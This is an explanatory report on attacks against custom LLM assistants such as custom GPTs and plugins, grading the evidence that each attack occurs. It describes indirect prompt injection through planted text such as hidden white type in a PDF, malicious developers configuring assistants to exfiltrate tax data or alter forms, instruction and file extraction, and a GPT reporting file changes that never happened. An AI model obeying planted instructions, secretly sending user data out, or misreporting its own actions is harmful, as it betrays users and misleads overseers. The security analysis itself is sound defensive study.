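# Attacks on third-party LLM assistants: which theoretical risks have been observed in the real world

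## Custom assistants, who can attack them and through what

A third-party assistant is an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), or an add-on to one, that someone other than the platform's owner configures and offers to other people. The platform, such as ChatGPT, supplies the model, the chat window and the computers. An outside developer, who often needs no programming skill, gives the assistant its purpose, such as tutoring chemistry, reviewing contracts or guiding customers through a shop's catalogue. This arrangement shares some security problems with app stores, since users tend to know little about who made the assistant. Unlike a conventional app, the assistant also takes its instructions in ordinary language, so people other than its developer can write text that it may follow as instructions.

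The best-known custom assistants are custom GPTs, which OpenAI launched on 6 November 2023. More than 30,000 were public before OpenAI opened its store for them, and by early 2024 the store held hundreds of thousands. OpenAI will retire custom GPTs on 11 December 2026, but their parts are still the easiest place to start learning about the subject, because their successors have most of the same parts under other names.

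### The parts of a custom GPT

A custom GPT might help people check their tax forms. Its users see a name, a short description and a few suggested opening questions. The developer sets up everything else under four headings.

The *instructions*, or system prompt, are written in prose and apply to every conversation. For the tax helper, they might be to ask for the form, check the arithmetic, point out empty fields, and decline to give legal advice. Users do not normally see them.

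*Knowledge files* are documents the assistant can draw on, such as the official guidance for each form. According to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, a developer can attach up to 20 of them, each up to 512 MB. The same document advises developers to put rules in the instructions and reference material in the files, but nothing prevents a developer from putting rules in a file, and the model receives passages from both as text.

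*Capabilities* are built-in tools that the developer switches on: web search, image generation, an editor for longer documents, and Code Interpreter, which runs Python programs. With Code Interpreter, the tax helper can add up columns reliably. Switching it on also lets users download the knowledge files, which a developer may not expect.

*Actions* connect the assistant to outside services. The developer pastes in a machine-readable description of a service that gives its server address, its operations and the details each operation requires. When a conversation calls for one of those operations, the model fills in the details from what the user has written, and ChatGPT sends the request. OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* lists three login options. The first is no login. The second is an API key, a secret code that the developer stores once and that works for all users. The third is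 OAuth, the "sign in with your account" procedure, in which each user gives the assistant access to their own account.

Actions matter more to security than the other three parts because they can send user data to the developer. GPT builders cannot read users' conversations with their GPTs, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*. A dishonest developer of a tax helper therefore needs another way to get the data, and an action is convenient because it sends relevant parts of the user's input to a server that the developer may own. ChatGPT may ask the user to approve the request first, depending on the type of action and how the developer set it up. A public GPT with actions must link to a privacy policy, but OpenAI does not audit or control what the outside service does with the data.

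A custom GPT has no access to ChatGPT's saved memory or to the user's earlier conversations, which limits the damage. But on the web version of ChatGPT, a user can bring a GPT into an ongoing conversation by typing its name after an @ sign, and the conversation keeps its context. Someone who discusses their finances with ordinary ChatGPT and then calls in the tax helper has, in effect, shared that discussion with it.

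### Five channels

*Opening A Pandora's Box* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a Purdue University study of custom GPTs, groups the ways data enters and leaves them into five channels.

| Channel | What passes through it | In the tax-form helper |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Typed messages and the model's replies | The user describes last year's income |
| Files | Uploads from user and developer, and files the assistant alters or creates | The user uploads a form and downloads a corrected copy |
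| Network | Web searches, and requests to addresses the developer specified | The assistant looks up this year's thresholds |
| Executed code | Programs that run on the platform's machine | A short Python program adds up the deductions |
| Authentication | Access to the user's accounts on other services | The assistant puts the filing deadline in the user's calendar |

The user does not control all of this traffic. The model can start a web search by itself when a question seems to need current information, and the developer's instructions can set when the assistant contacts a particular site. Code can come from the user's message, the developer's instructions or an uploaded file. When Tao and colleagues examined the system, GPTs did not directly run programs in languages other than Python, such as the shell scripts that control an operating system, but they often translated such programs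 into Python and ran that.

A single attack can use several channels in turn. For example, a tax form arrives as a file, a program extracts the taxpayer's name and number, and a network request sends them out. The conversation shows only a remark about a missing signature.

### Who attacks whom

The developer of a custom assistant may attack its users. In the Purdue example, a user asks a GPT to correct a tax form. The GPT corrects the grammar, but it also changes the Social Security number, which makes the form invalid, and secretly sends the user's details to an outside address. The user has no obvious reason to suspect either. A malicious developer can use all five channels, including the login to the user's other accounts.

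In other cases, the developer is honest and the user is the attacker. The user usually wants the developer's work, and coaxes the assistant into revealing its instructions or files so that they can publish a copy. How serious this is depends on what the instructions or files contain. A tax helper's instructions may be a page of common sense or a small business's entire product. Tao and colleagues add that a malicious user can also attack other users by studying which websites an assistant consults, setting up imitations of them, and waiting for the assistant to lead people there.

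Developers and users can also cooperate. A developer might publish an assistant that gives out instructions for making weapons, or that has malicious software among its knowledge files, for users who want this material. Neither the developer nor the user is deceived, and both break the platform's rules. The platform becomes a distributor, and the victims are third parties. This is misuse of an assistant more than an attack on one. Finding such an assistant in a store is enough to show that this misuse occurs, whereas showing theft from a user requires proof that data was transferred.

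These three cases are combinations of an honest or malicious developer with an honest or malicious user. The fourth combination, in which both are honest, is also open to attack. An outsider who has never configured or talked to the assistant can plant text where the assistant will later read it, such as on a web page, in an email or in a shared document. Suppose the developer of the tax helper is honest, and so is an accountant who uses it to go through papers that clients send in. One client's PDF could still contain a line addressed to the assistant, in white type on a white background, that gives a different bank account for the refund.

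Connections to email and chat services have helped outside attackers, since sending someone a message requires no permission from them. Users can also set ChatGPT to act on incoming messages without being asked each time. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives, when someone posts in a Slack channel, or when there is activity on a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to a program's code). With the Gmail trigger, a stranger can choose both what the assistant reads and when it reads it.

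### Prompt injection

Users and outsiders cannot edit the developer's settings, so those who attack an assistant usually use prompt injection, which means getting the model to treat text as an instruction even though the text's author has no authority over the assistant.

In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something that makes the assistant disregard its developer's instructions. For example, the user may pose as the developer or wrap a forbidden request in a harmless-looking task such as translation. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider who puts instructions in content that the assistant reads while working for someone else. The white type in the PDF is an example. Direct injection mostly threatens the developer's secrets and the platform's rules, while indirect injection threatens the user, who sees at most the result.

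A malicious developer doesn't need prompt injection, because the developer writes the assistant's instructions. A tax helper instructed to alter Social Security numbers is working as configured when it does so. Making the model more resistant to injection would do little to prevent this. Protection has to come from store review, limits on what actions can send, and training the model to refuse harmful instructions.

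Both kinds of injection exploit the way a language model receives text. Before each reply, the platform assembles one long sequence containing its own rules, the developer's instructions, passages from the knowledge files, the conversation so far, and any results from searches and connected services. Markers show where each part begins. The model uses the whole sequence to calculate a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The system picks one fragment and appends it, and the calculation starts again. Commands have no separate channel, so a sentence in an uploaded PDF feeds into the same calculation as a sentence in the developer's instructions. The PDF has to affect the assistant's replies, because otherwise the assistant would be useless for checking it.

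Databases have a related weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a web form and a carelessly written site passes it to the database as part of its own command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the database the command with blanks in it and supplying the values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. Chat assistants in general use have no equally firm barrier between instructions and data.

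It would be hard to stop assistants from following instructions in documents without making them much less useful. The official guide to a tax form, for example, consists largely of instructions that a good tax helper should follow, such as entering the smaller of two amounts or skipping a part if you are single. A blanket rule against obeying anything found in a document would stop an attacker who hides instructions in white type, but it would also keep the tax helper from using the guide. The model therefore has to work out whose instructions to follow, and on what matters, partly from text that the attacker wrote.

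AI companies train their models to rank instructions by source. The platform's rules come first, then the developer's, then the user's, and text from web pages or files has no authority of its own. This training makes injections fail more often, but following the ranking is a learned tendency, and an attacker whose first wording fails can try another.

Platforms therefore also limit what a misled assistant can do. In ChatGPT, an add-on can reach only the content that its account connection permits, and some operations require the user's approval. These controls limit the harm, but they are less effective against misuse of the access an assistant already has. If an assistant may read a whole mailbox to find one receipt, a successful planted instruction can make it search the same mailbox for something else. An approval request helps only if the user notices that something is wrong with it.

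### From custom GPTs to plugins

OpenAI has used the word "plugin" for two different products. The 2023 plugins were add-ons that connected ChatGPT to outside services, and their store held just over a thousand. OpenAI blocked new conversations with them on 19 March 2024 and ended the remaining ones on 9 April, citing the popularity of custom GPTs. The 2026 plugins are now replacing custom GPTs.

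OpenAI announced this second change on 11 September 2026. Owners of personal accounts can no longer create GPTs, and the same restriction took effect on 26 October for the affected workspaces on the Enterprise plan, which is for large organisations. Existing GPTs stop working on 11 December, or on 11 February 2027 in workspaces that have an approved deferral or fall under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, the date for a public GPT depends on where its creator built it, so a GPT from an Enterprise workspace follows that workspace's timetable even for users with personal accounts. Some public GPTs could therefore keep working until February.

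OpenAI's *Plugin architecture* describes the two main components of a 2026 plugin package, skills and MCP servers. A skill is a folder with a text file of instructions for a certain kind of task, sometimes with reference documents, templates or scripts. An MCP (Model Context Protocol) server is a program that uses a common standard to offer the model a set of tools and connect it to outside systems. Users see these connections as apps, each linking ChatGPT to a service such as Slack or Google Drive. A plugin may consist of skills alone.

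The tax helper's instructions would become a skill, and its knowledge files can go with them. Its custom actions would not transfer automatically, and the developer would often have to rebuild them as an app or an MCP server. The new plugin also starts out private, according to Digital Matters' *Custom GPT Retirement on December 11* (2026), so the developer would have to share it again. A malicious GPT would therefore not automatically keep its custom actions or its audience when converted to a plugin.

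Other companies offer close equivalents. Google has Gems, which are custom versions of its Gemini assistant, and Anthropic has skills and plugins for Claude. Microsoft moved its efforts to business customers. It closed its consumer GPT builder in July 2024 after a few months, according to ZDNET's *Microsoft scraps Copilot Pro GPT Builder after just 3 months*.

Users had to open a custom GPT or call it by name, whereas ChatGPT uses an installed plugin automatically whenever it seems relevant, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*. A third party's instructions can thus enter a conversation that the user began for another purpose. Plugins can also include local apps that run on the user's own computer, where a harmful program can reach more than it could in Code Interpreter, which ran its programs on a machine at OpenAI's end.

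OpenAI reviews a plugin before it enters the public directory. A developer who later changes a skill has to submit a new package, but ChatGPT picks up changes to the MCP server without one, and eligible changes go live after automated checks. The developer may control the infrastructure the server runs on and can observe the requests that reach it. The developer of a tax helper could therefore start keeping what users send after the review. Checking the plugin's package would not reveal this, because it would happen entirely on the developer's side.

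## How an attack comes to count as validated

Tao and colleagues list 26 attack vectors against custom GPTs, each a route by which an attacker can cause a particular kind of harm, and count 19 as "partially or fully validated in real-world settings". They use that phrase mainly for tests they ran themselves, rather than for attacks by criminals. Security organisations grade this sort of evidence on other scales, and an attack can reach the top of one scale without qualifying for another.

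### Four scales in use

The Purdue scale has three marks. "Validated" means that the researchers confirmed the attack in a real-world setting. "Partially validated" means that some aspects of the attack are hard to validate or could affect the real system. The lowest mark is for attacks that the researchers consider possible in theory but did not test because testing could affect the real system. In practice, these attacks might be easy or impossible. The total of 19 includes both validated and partially validated attacks.

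MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. In September 2025 it added a "technique maturity" field, which MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. A *feasible* technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A *demonstrated* one has worked in a red-team exercise, where testers act as attackers, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system. A *realized* one has been used by a real attacker in a real-world incident. Readers can now filter the catalogue by maturity, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026).

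ATLAS grades techniques, and a technique can apply to many products. One entry covers getting an AI agent to exfiltrate data (move it to a place the attacker can read) by calling one of its own tools. A single criminal attack on any company's agent could make that technique "realized", but would be little evidence that it works through a custom GPT's actions. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes a batch of ATLAS case studies as based on real attacks or realistic red-team exercises, so a case study does not always involve a victim.

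The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 has a metric called Exploit Maturity, which CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* sets out in full:

- *Unreported*: there is no known public proof-of-concept code (a program that demonstrates the attack), no known report of an attempt, and no known public tool that makes attempts easier.
- *Proof-of-Concept*: such code is public, but there are still no known attempts or tools.
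- *Attacked*: someone has reported attacks, successful or not, or tools that simplify attacks exist, even privately.
- *Not Defined*: the assessor has not chosen a value.

A flaw can therefore count as "Attacked" before anyone has exploited it, if a toolkit for doing so exists. Missing information also keeps the score high, because FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the official specification, treats an undefined value as the worst case. Confirmation that nobody has exploited the flaw or published a way to do so, for example, lowers the score. Older versions of the metric graded how reliably an exploit worked, up to code that works in every situation. Version 4.0 dropped those grades, so an attack that nearly always fails can receive the same value as one that nearly always works.

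The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for a listing. The flaw must have a CVE number, which identifies it in the public register of software flaws, and a clear remedy, such as an update. There must also be reliable evidence of active exploitation, meaning that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission.

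Failed attempts to exploit a flaw count as active exploitation, including attacks on a honeypot, a decoy that defenders set up to attract intruders. Scanning for vulnerable systems, security research and proof-of-concept code do not count. CISA replaced the directive behind the catalogue in June 2026, but a listing is still one of four factors that determine how quickly federal agencies must fix a flaw, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*.

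CISA's test suits ordinary software better than it suits assistants. A custom GPT for tax help whose developer told it to steal from its users has no CVE number and no patch, so it could keep stealing for years without qualifying. A planted sentence in plain English is also not obviously "malicious code". The AI-related entries of 2026 include conventional flaws in programs that people use to build or run AI systems. In August CISA listed a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, that let strangers run code on a server without logging in, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA had added LiteLLM, another program used around AI models, by early September.

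### Four questions that the scales mix

When researchers build a malicious custom GPT on ChatGPT and test it themselves, the platform is live, but the assistant exists only for the test. The test shows how the real model behaves and what the real screen displays. It doesn't show whether a store reviewer would have caught the GPT or whether anybody would have used it.

Whether an attack counts as validated depends partly on whether every step was run. To steal a Social Security number, an assistant has to pick it out of the form and send it somewhere the attacker can read it. In one Purdue example, the GPT copies the user's tax information into a file in its own workspace. Some versions of the theft require this step, but Tao and colleagues also found that ChatGPT gave different users different virtual machines, so a developer who opened the GPT from another account would not find the file.

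The assistant's account of events is also poor evidence. In two of the Purdue tests, the GPT reported a change to its files, but the researchers checked and found none. Proof that an attack chain is complete has to come from outside the conversation, such as from the log of the server that received the data.

Researchers who search the web for planted instructions use "validated" in yet another sense. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and some additional sources for suspicious phrases. It found 31,206 candidates and confirmed that 15,387 functioned as instructions to an automated model, rather than, say, as quotations in a tutorial. It separately tested whether the instructions would work, in 5,200 trials on 13 models. Compliance reached at most 8%, for smaller models that read the page as plain text, and was between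 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

These instructions do exist on the web, but few seem likely to work any given time an AI system reads them. Some of the people who planted them run websites and want to keep AI systems from copying their content, so they are not attackers in the usual sense.

None of the four scales has a separate grade for attacks that caused harm. A real attacker can fail, or can target a system that nobody uses. CVSS and CISA put failed and successful attacks in the same category, and the ATLAS definition of "realized" requires a real incident but doesn't require that the attacker gained anything. The Purdue marks record only whether the attack can be done.

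### Five levels of evidence

None of these scales was designed for third-party assistants, so the following sections sort the evidence with a simpler one that has no official standing.

1. **Argued.** Someone has explained how the attack would work, but has not shown it.
2. **Shown on the researcher's own assistant.** The researcher built the assistant, usually on a live platform, and played the victim too.
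3. **Shown on assistants or products run by others.** The researcher extracted files from a stranger's GPT, for example, or made ChatGPT itself leak data from a test account.
4. **Attempted by attackers.** Someone outside research has tried it, with or without success.
5. **Succeeded against real victims.** People or organisations lost data, money or control of an account.

The levels are not strictly cumulative. Some observed attempts show no sign that they would succeed, including most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found. Such a level 4 observation is good evidence that someone wants to carry out the attack, but poor evidence that the attack can work. A level 3 demonstration that succeeds nine times out of ten is much better evidence that it can.

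Attackers can also act before any researcher publishes a demonstration, so waiting for one before taking a flaw seriously can be too late. In March 2026 the developers of Langflow fixed an earlier flaw, and a detailed description appeared on GitHub. The security company Sysdig saw the first attempts to exploit it within 20 hours, when no proof-of-concept code was public, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026). Working from the description alone, the attackers stole keys and passwords.

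### One attack, graded as the proof improves

This table uses the example of a tax helper that secretly copies a user's tax details for its developer. Each row adds to the evidence in the rows above it. The CVSS column assumes that the platform's failure to stop the hidden transfer counts as a flaw, which is debatable. The CISA column covers only the condition about active exploitation, because the attack would probably still lack a CVE number.

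| What is known | Purdue mark | ATLAS maturity | CVSS 4.0 | CISA's exploitation condition | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher describes the attack but holds back from testing it | Realizable in theory | None | Unreported | Not met | 1 |
| The researcher's own GPT copies an invented number into a file, and the test stops there | Partially validated | Feasible | Unreported | Not met | 2 |
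| The GPT sends the number to the researcher's server, and the researcher publishes a working demonstration | Validated | Demonstrated | Proof-of-Concept | Not met | 2 |
| A stranger's published tax helper sends an invented number to a server that its privacy policy does not mention | Validated | Demonstrated | Proof-of-Concept | Not met | 3 |
| The stranger's hidden instructions order the theft, but no real user is known to have entered a number | Validated | Realized, arguably | Attacked | Arguable | 4 |
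| The stranger's server holds real taxpayers' numbers | Validated | Realized | Attacked | Arguable | 5 |

The Purdue score reaches its maximum in the third row, where the attack is still a test with a made-up number and no crime has taken place. The CVSS and CISA entries change when an attacker appears, but they stay the same between the last two rows, although only the last row has victims.

The fourth row is the hardest to grade. A transfer to an undisclosed server looks suspicious, but the developer may have copied a standard logging setup without thinking about tax forms. The case stays at level 3 until there is evidence of intent, such as an instruction to hide the transfer from the user. Researchers who survey assistant stores constantly encounter this problem, because they can observe data collection much more easily than the reason for it.

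### What researchers may not test

Some of these rows are hard for an honest researcher to reach. In many countries it is a crime to enter a computer system without permission, even with good intentions, and a platform can close the account of anyone who breaks its terms. OpenAI permits some testing, but its rules for reporting security flaws, as published by Bugcrowd, a company that runs flaw-reporting schemes, limit researchers to their own accounts unless OpenAI authorises otherwise. If a flaw exposes other people's data, researchers must stop, report it at once and delete their copies.

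OpenAI (2026) announced a second scheme in March for abuse and safety problems that may not count as security flaws. These include third-party prompt injections that hijack a user's agent or leak the user's data. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, researchers must use their own test accounts as victims, and testing must not put real accounts at risk. These rules are sensible, but a researcher who follows them cannot produce level 5 evidence, however serious the flaw. The researcher can show at most that a real victim would have lost something.

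Tests of MCP servers must also respect the terms of any third party involved. This is a problem when the third party is the suspected attacker, because a developer whose terms forbid security testing would put its server out of bounds for the scheme, whether or not the server is malicious.

The scheme also accepts a hijack only if it works at least 50% of the time. Some threshold is understandable, because engineers need to reproduce a problem before they can fix it, but an attack too unreliable to earn a reward can still be worthwhile for a criminal. If a planted instruction works on one assistant in 50, an attacker who gets it in front of 10,000 assistants would succeed about 200 times.

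*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes safe harbours for people who test AI systems in good faith under disclosed rules. These would protect researchers from legal claims and account loss if they could show they had met the conditions. AI companies could offer much of this protection by contract, without waiting for legislation. Safe harbours would bring more attacks up to level 3. They would help less with tests that endanger bystanders, because legal protection for researchers doesn't protect people whose data leaks during a test.

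That danger is why the Purdue researchers did not try some attacks. Proving that a popular GPT can knock a website offline would mean flooding a website with requests, and proving that code can escape from its virtual machine into the host computer would mean breaking into a machine that may be serving other customers. The attacks that could do the most widespread damage are therefore among the least tested, and a low level of evidence for them is due more to the researchers' restraint than to a lack of danger.

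### What keeps incidents out of sight

Conversations with assistants are private, which protects users but also keeps outsiders from seeing attacks. Tao and colleagues point out that monitoring chats in real time for malicious users would sacrifice some of that privacy. An honest developer whose GPT is under attack cannot read the conversations either. The platform is better placed to detect attacks, but a request to a developer's server may look the same whether the developer uses the data to answer the question or to fraudulently open a credit card.

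Records may also be missing. Tao and colleagues asked a GPT for its virtual machine's identifier in separate sessions with the same user and got a different one each time. They took this as a sign that the logging might be too weak to link an action to a person afterwards. They could see the system only from outside, so OpenAI may well have had better records. But when an action sends data to the developer's server, the developer, who is also the suspect, holds the most useful log of what happened next.

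Victims would struggle to supply the missing evidence. A person who finds a false tax return in their name has probably also given their tax ID number to an employer, a bank and several websites, so they have little reason to suspect a chat with an assistant about a form eight months earlier. Even if they do, the assistant may be gone. Once custom GPTs stop working, outsiders will no longer be able to test a suspicious one by entering an invented number and seeing where it goes.

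Companies that know of a problem often have reasons to say little, including embarrassment, lawsuits and the risk of helping other attackers. By March 2026 OpenAI's security bug bounty had rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The total doesn't show what the flaws were, or whether attackers had found them first. Government lists can also give little detail. SecurityWeek noted that some flaws in CISA's catalogue had no apparent public report of malicious use, although CISA confirmed that attackers had exploited every one. In September 2024 MITRE opened a website for sharing AI incidents, but it can only collect what organisations notice and choose to send.

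### Vendors' reports and the meaning of silence

Much of the public evidence about real attackers comes from companies that sell protection against them. These companies have sensors on customers' networks and decoys across the internet, so they see attacks that academics cannot, but they also benefit when customers are worried. In the Langflow case, Sysdig, which sells runtime detection, reported the attacks and called runtime detection essential in the same statement. Such a report can be accurate even if the advice is self-interested. A report deserves more trust when it names the targeted product, describes what the attacker did, and separates attempts from successes.

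Attempts are easier to count than successful attacks, and the totals can be large. According to The Hacker News, researchers at Palo Alto Networks, another security company, said that one hacker using an AI agent had tried to exploit more than 460 targets. At least one of the agent's attacks on Langflow failed because of how the target was set up, and the agent then looked for other flaws.

A government listing is useful corroboration of a reported attack, but it may not be independent. CISA receives evidence from vendors and researchers and has bought subscriptions to threat-intelligence services, according to SC Magazine's *CISA details known exploited vulnerabilities considerations*. When a company reports an attack and CISA then lists the flaw, both may be relying on the same observations.

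Security vendors have an incentive to report too many attacks, and platforms too few. Under-reporting seems the worse problem for data theft through third-party assistants, because a security company watching a customer's network does not normally see what passes between ChatGPT and a developer's server. A reader can reasonably doubt a dramatic vendor report and still think that more attacks have happened than anyone has published.

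The more likely the public would have been to hear of an attack, the more strongly a lack of reports suggests that it has not happened. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain kind of theft has happened, and a 20% chance that it would have been reported by now if it had. The chance that it happened and went unreported is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%, and the chance that it never happened is 70%. If there are no reports, they should lower their estimate from 30% to 24/94, or about 26%. If they had thought such a theft would have a 90% chance of being reported, their estimate would fall to about 4%.

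These figures are invented, but security agencies take the underlying problem seriously. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026), the US standards agency NIST has proposed a metric, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities, that estimates the probability that attackers have already used a flaw. Such an estimate would be unnecessary if lists of known cases were complete.

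A lack of reports is also stronger evidence against some attacks than others. If a custom GPT had flooded a large website with requests, the site's owners would have noticed and would probably have complained in public. But a user might not notice a GPT copying their tax number while correcting a form, because the original number stays in place and they still get the corrected form.

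## Threat modelling tested on the live platform

Tao and colleagues posted their preprint on 31 December 2023, less than eight weeks after OpenAI launched custom GPTs and before the GPT Store opened. There were few past incidents to study, so they used threat modelling. They considered how someone could abuse each part of the system, then tried many of the resulting attacks on ChatGPT. *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a conference version published 18 months later, repeats the preprint's totals of 26 attack vectors, 19 of them partially or fully validated.

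### STRIDE

Threat modellers usually begin with a diagram of where data flows through a system and where it crosses between parties that don't trust each other. They then look for threats at each crossing. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* follows this order. In the custom GPT study, five channels (conversation, files, network, executed code and authentication) take the place of the diagram.

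A modeller who lists whatever comes to mind will miss things, so many use a checklist. STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg described at Microsoft in 1999, is one of the best known. Its letters stand for six kinds of threat:

- *Spoofing*: passing as someone or something else, as when a malicious website imitates a trusted one.
- *Tampering*: changing data in a way that harms its users.
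- *Repudiation*: doing something and then denying it, because no record ties the act to the person.
- *Information disclosure*: seeing or taking data without authorisation.
- *Denial of service*: overloading a system so that other people can't use it.
- *Elevation of privilege*: gaining more access than one should have.

For each category, Tao and colleagues asked what a malicious developer, a malicious user, or the two together could do through the five channels. They identified 15 named attack vectors, with at least two in each category. This method is good at finding attacks that nobody has tried yet, but it doesn't show how likely they are. Denial of service, for example, is on the list because it is one of the six categories, whether or not any criminal would use a tax helper for it.

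The table below lists the study's evidence for each attack vector. The last column rates the strongest evidence on the five-level scale, where 1 means argued but not demonstrated, 2 means demonstrated on the researcher's own assistant, and 3 means demonstrated on an assistant run by someone else.

| Category | Attack vector | Attacker | Proof offered | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Domain name spoofing | Developer | Screenshots of an action that contacts an address the developer chose while the chat shows only the domain | 2 |
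| Spoofing | Website spoofing | Developer; user | Screenshot of a GPT that adds hidden keywords to a web search; no example with a malicious user | 2 |
| Tampering | Direct content manipulation | Developer; user; both | Screenshots of an insult inserted into a text, an altered helper file, and a mock malware file | 2 |
| Tampering | Event-triggered execution | Developer | Screenshot of a GPT that returns a mock malware file when the user asks for a corrected Word document | 2 |
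| Tampering | Shared content tainting | User | The GPT reported creating a file, but a second account could not find it | 1 |
| Tampering | File permission changes | User | The GPT reported a change, but a check found none | 1 |
| Repudiation | Identity theft | Developer | None | 1 |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation bypass | Developer; user | Screenshots of different machine identifiers in two sessions | 1 |
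| Information disclosure | Phishing | Developer; user | Screenshot of a weather GPT that adds the developer's link; no example with a malicious user | 2 |
| Information disclosure | Private information gathering | Developer; user | A user's text copied to a file within the session; instructions extracted from a public GPT | 3 |
| Information disclosure | Host information and volume disclosure | Developer; user; both | Screenshots of system details; files downloaded from a public GPT | 3 |
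| Denial of service | Distributed denial of service | Developer | Illustration only | 1 |
| Denial of service | Fork bomb | User | Illustration only | 1 |
| Elevation of privilege | Account manipulation | Developer | None | 1 |
| Elevation of privilege | Escape to host | Developer; user; both | Illustration only | 1 |

Two of the 15 vectors are at level 3, five at level 2, and eight at level 1. That is a much lower share than 19 out of 26, partly because an attack that failed when the researchers checked it does not count towards a higher level on the five-level scale.

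### Where 26 and 19 come from

The total of 26 seems to count each vector once for every kind of attacker who could use it. Website spoofing, for example, counts twice, because either a developer or a user could do it. Counting this way from the table printed in both versions of the study gives 3 attacks for spoofing, 6 for tampering, 3 for repudiation, 7 for information disclosure, 2 for denial of service and 4 for elevation of privilege, which add up to 25. The difference may be an addition error, or an attack may have been removed from the table without the total being corrected.

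The count of 19 validated attacks is harder to reconstruct. Five vectors, which make up seven of the 25 attacks, have no screenshots: identity theft, distributed denial of service, the fork bomb, account manipulation and escape to host. Since 26 minus 19 is also seven, these may be the attacks left out of the validated total. In that case the table supports 18 out of 25, almost the same proportion as 19 out of 26.

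Two of those 18, website spoofing and phishing by a malicious user, have no example because they were considered similar to the developer's versions. The results for the victim may be similar, but the attacks take more work for a malicious user. A malicious developer only has to write a link into the GPT's instructions, whereas a malicious user has to extract the instructions of someone else's GPT, work out what it will search for, build a website to match, and get a search engine to return that website to strangers. Two others, shared content tainting and file permission changes, were tested but didn't work.

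Some entries also overlap. In the identity theft vector, a GPT uses the login a user has granted to act as that user in another application. In account manipulation, it uses the same kind of login to read the user's email or send phishing messages. They fall under different STRIDE categories because one makes an action hard to disown and the other gives the attacker extra power, but a defender would probably treat them as a single problem. Tao and colleagues write that the GPT would gain "full access" to the account. Its actual access would depend on the permissions the user had approved, and they don't test this.

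### Attacks on strangers' GPTs

The study calls some of its screenshots "real cases" and others "simulated". The difference is not always clear, but "real" seems to mean that the researchers ran the test on ChatGPT itself. Neither label means that a criminal was involved. In the "real case" of phishing, the planted link appears in the GPT's instructions beside the chat, so the researchers had evidently built the GPT themselves.

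One group of screenshots comes from GPTs that other people had published, with the researchers acting as the malicious user. When a developer switches on Code Interpreter, the uploaded files sit in a known folder on the session's virtual machine, and a user can ask the GPT to run a short program that lists them. The researchers used this method to view and download private files from a public GPT. They also extracted hidden instructions. The file extraction is the best-supported attack in the study because the researchers obtained a stranger's files, so the harm is visible in the result.

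The extracted instructions included those of three GPTs, built for targeted advertising, dating advice and image generation. Tao and colleagues describe sentences in the advertising and dating GPTs' instructions as "quite disturbing" and say that the dating GPT's instructions conflict with OpenAI's ethical requirements. The image GPT's instructions contained an attempt to get around those requirements. They also included the user's exact prompt, which may have compromised confidentiality.

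The paper cites these three GPTs as real cases of a malicious developer serving malicious users, immediately after the example of a GPT that explains how to make a bomb. Its descriptions of them don't mention weapons or malware. The screenshots show that some developers had written objectionable instructions by the end of 2023, but they don't show that a market for bomb-making GPTs existed.

Users could also get the GPT to report its operating system, list of system accounts and disk space, but these details are less sensitive than they sound. The published example shows more than 9,000 terabytes of free space, which is surely too much for a disk set aside for one conversation. An attacker might use such details to look for a way out of the virtual machine, but they reveal little about any person.

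### What the screen hides

The grammar-checking GPT is one of the simplest and most complete demonstrations. The developer's instructions tell it to correct the user's text and insert a rude sentence about the user's boss. A user who didn't reread a corrected email could send the insult. Because the harmful text appears in the reply, a screenshot is enough to prove that the GPT will insert it, but not that users would miss it.

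Attacks that depend on a second website need more proof. In the domain spoofing test, a GPT that finds code on GitHub has an action whose address starts with GitHub's domain and ends with text the attacker chose. ChatGPT displays only that it is talking to GitHub. In the printed address, the attacker's text comes after the domain name, so it is a path, and the request still goes to GitHub's own servers. Tao and colleagues mistakenly call it a malicious "subdomain" and say that the user ends up on a malicious site. The label on the screen was accurate, if incomplete. The trick could hide which GitHub page the GPT was reading, and that page could belong to an attacker, since anyone can publish on GitHub, but it would not let a stranger's server pass as GitHub.

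In the website spoofing test, a weather GPT adds keywords to the user's question before searching the web. It puts a row of full stops before the keywords, so ChatGPT cuts off the displayed text before reaching them and the user sees only an ordinary question about the weather. This shows that a developer could steer a search without the user seeing it. To defraud the user, the attacker would also need a website that ranked highly for those keywords, and the study describes no such website.

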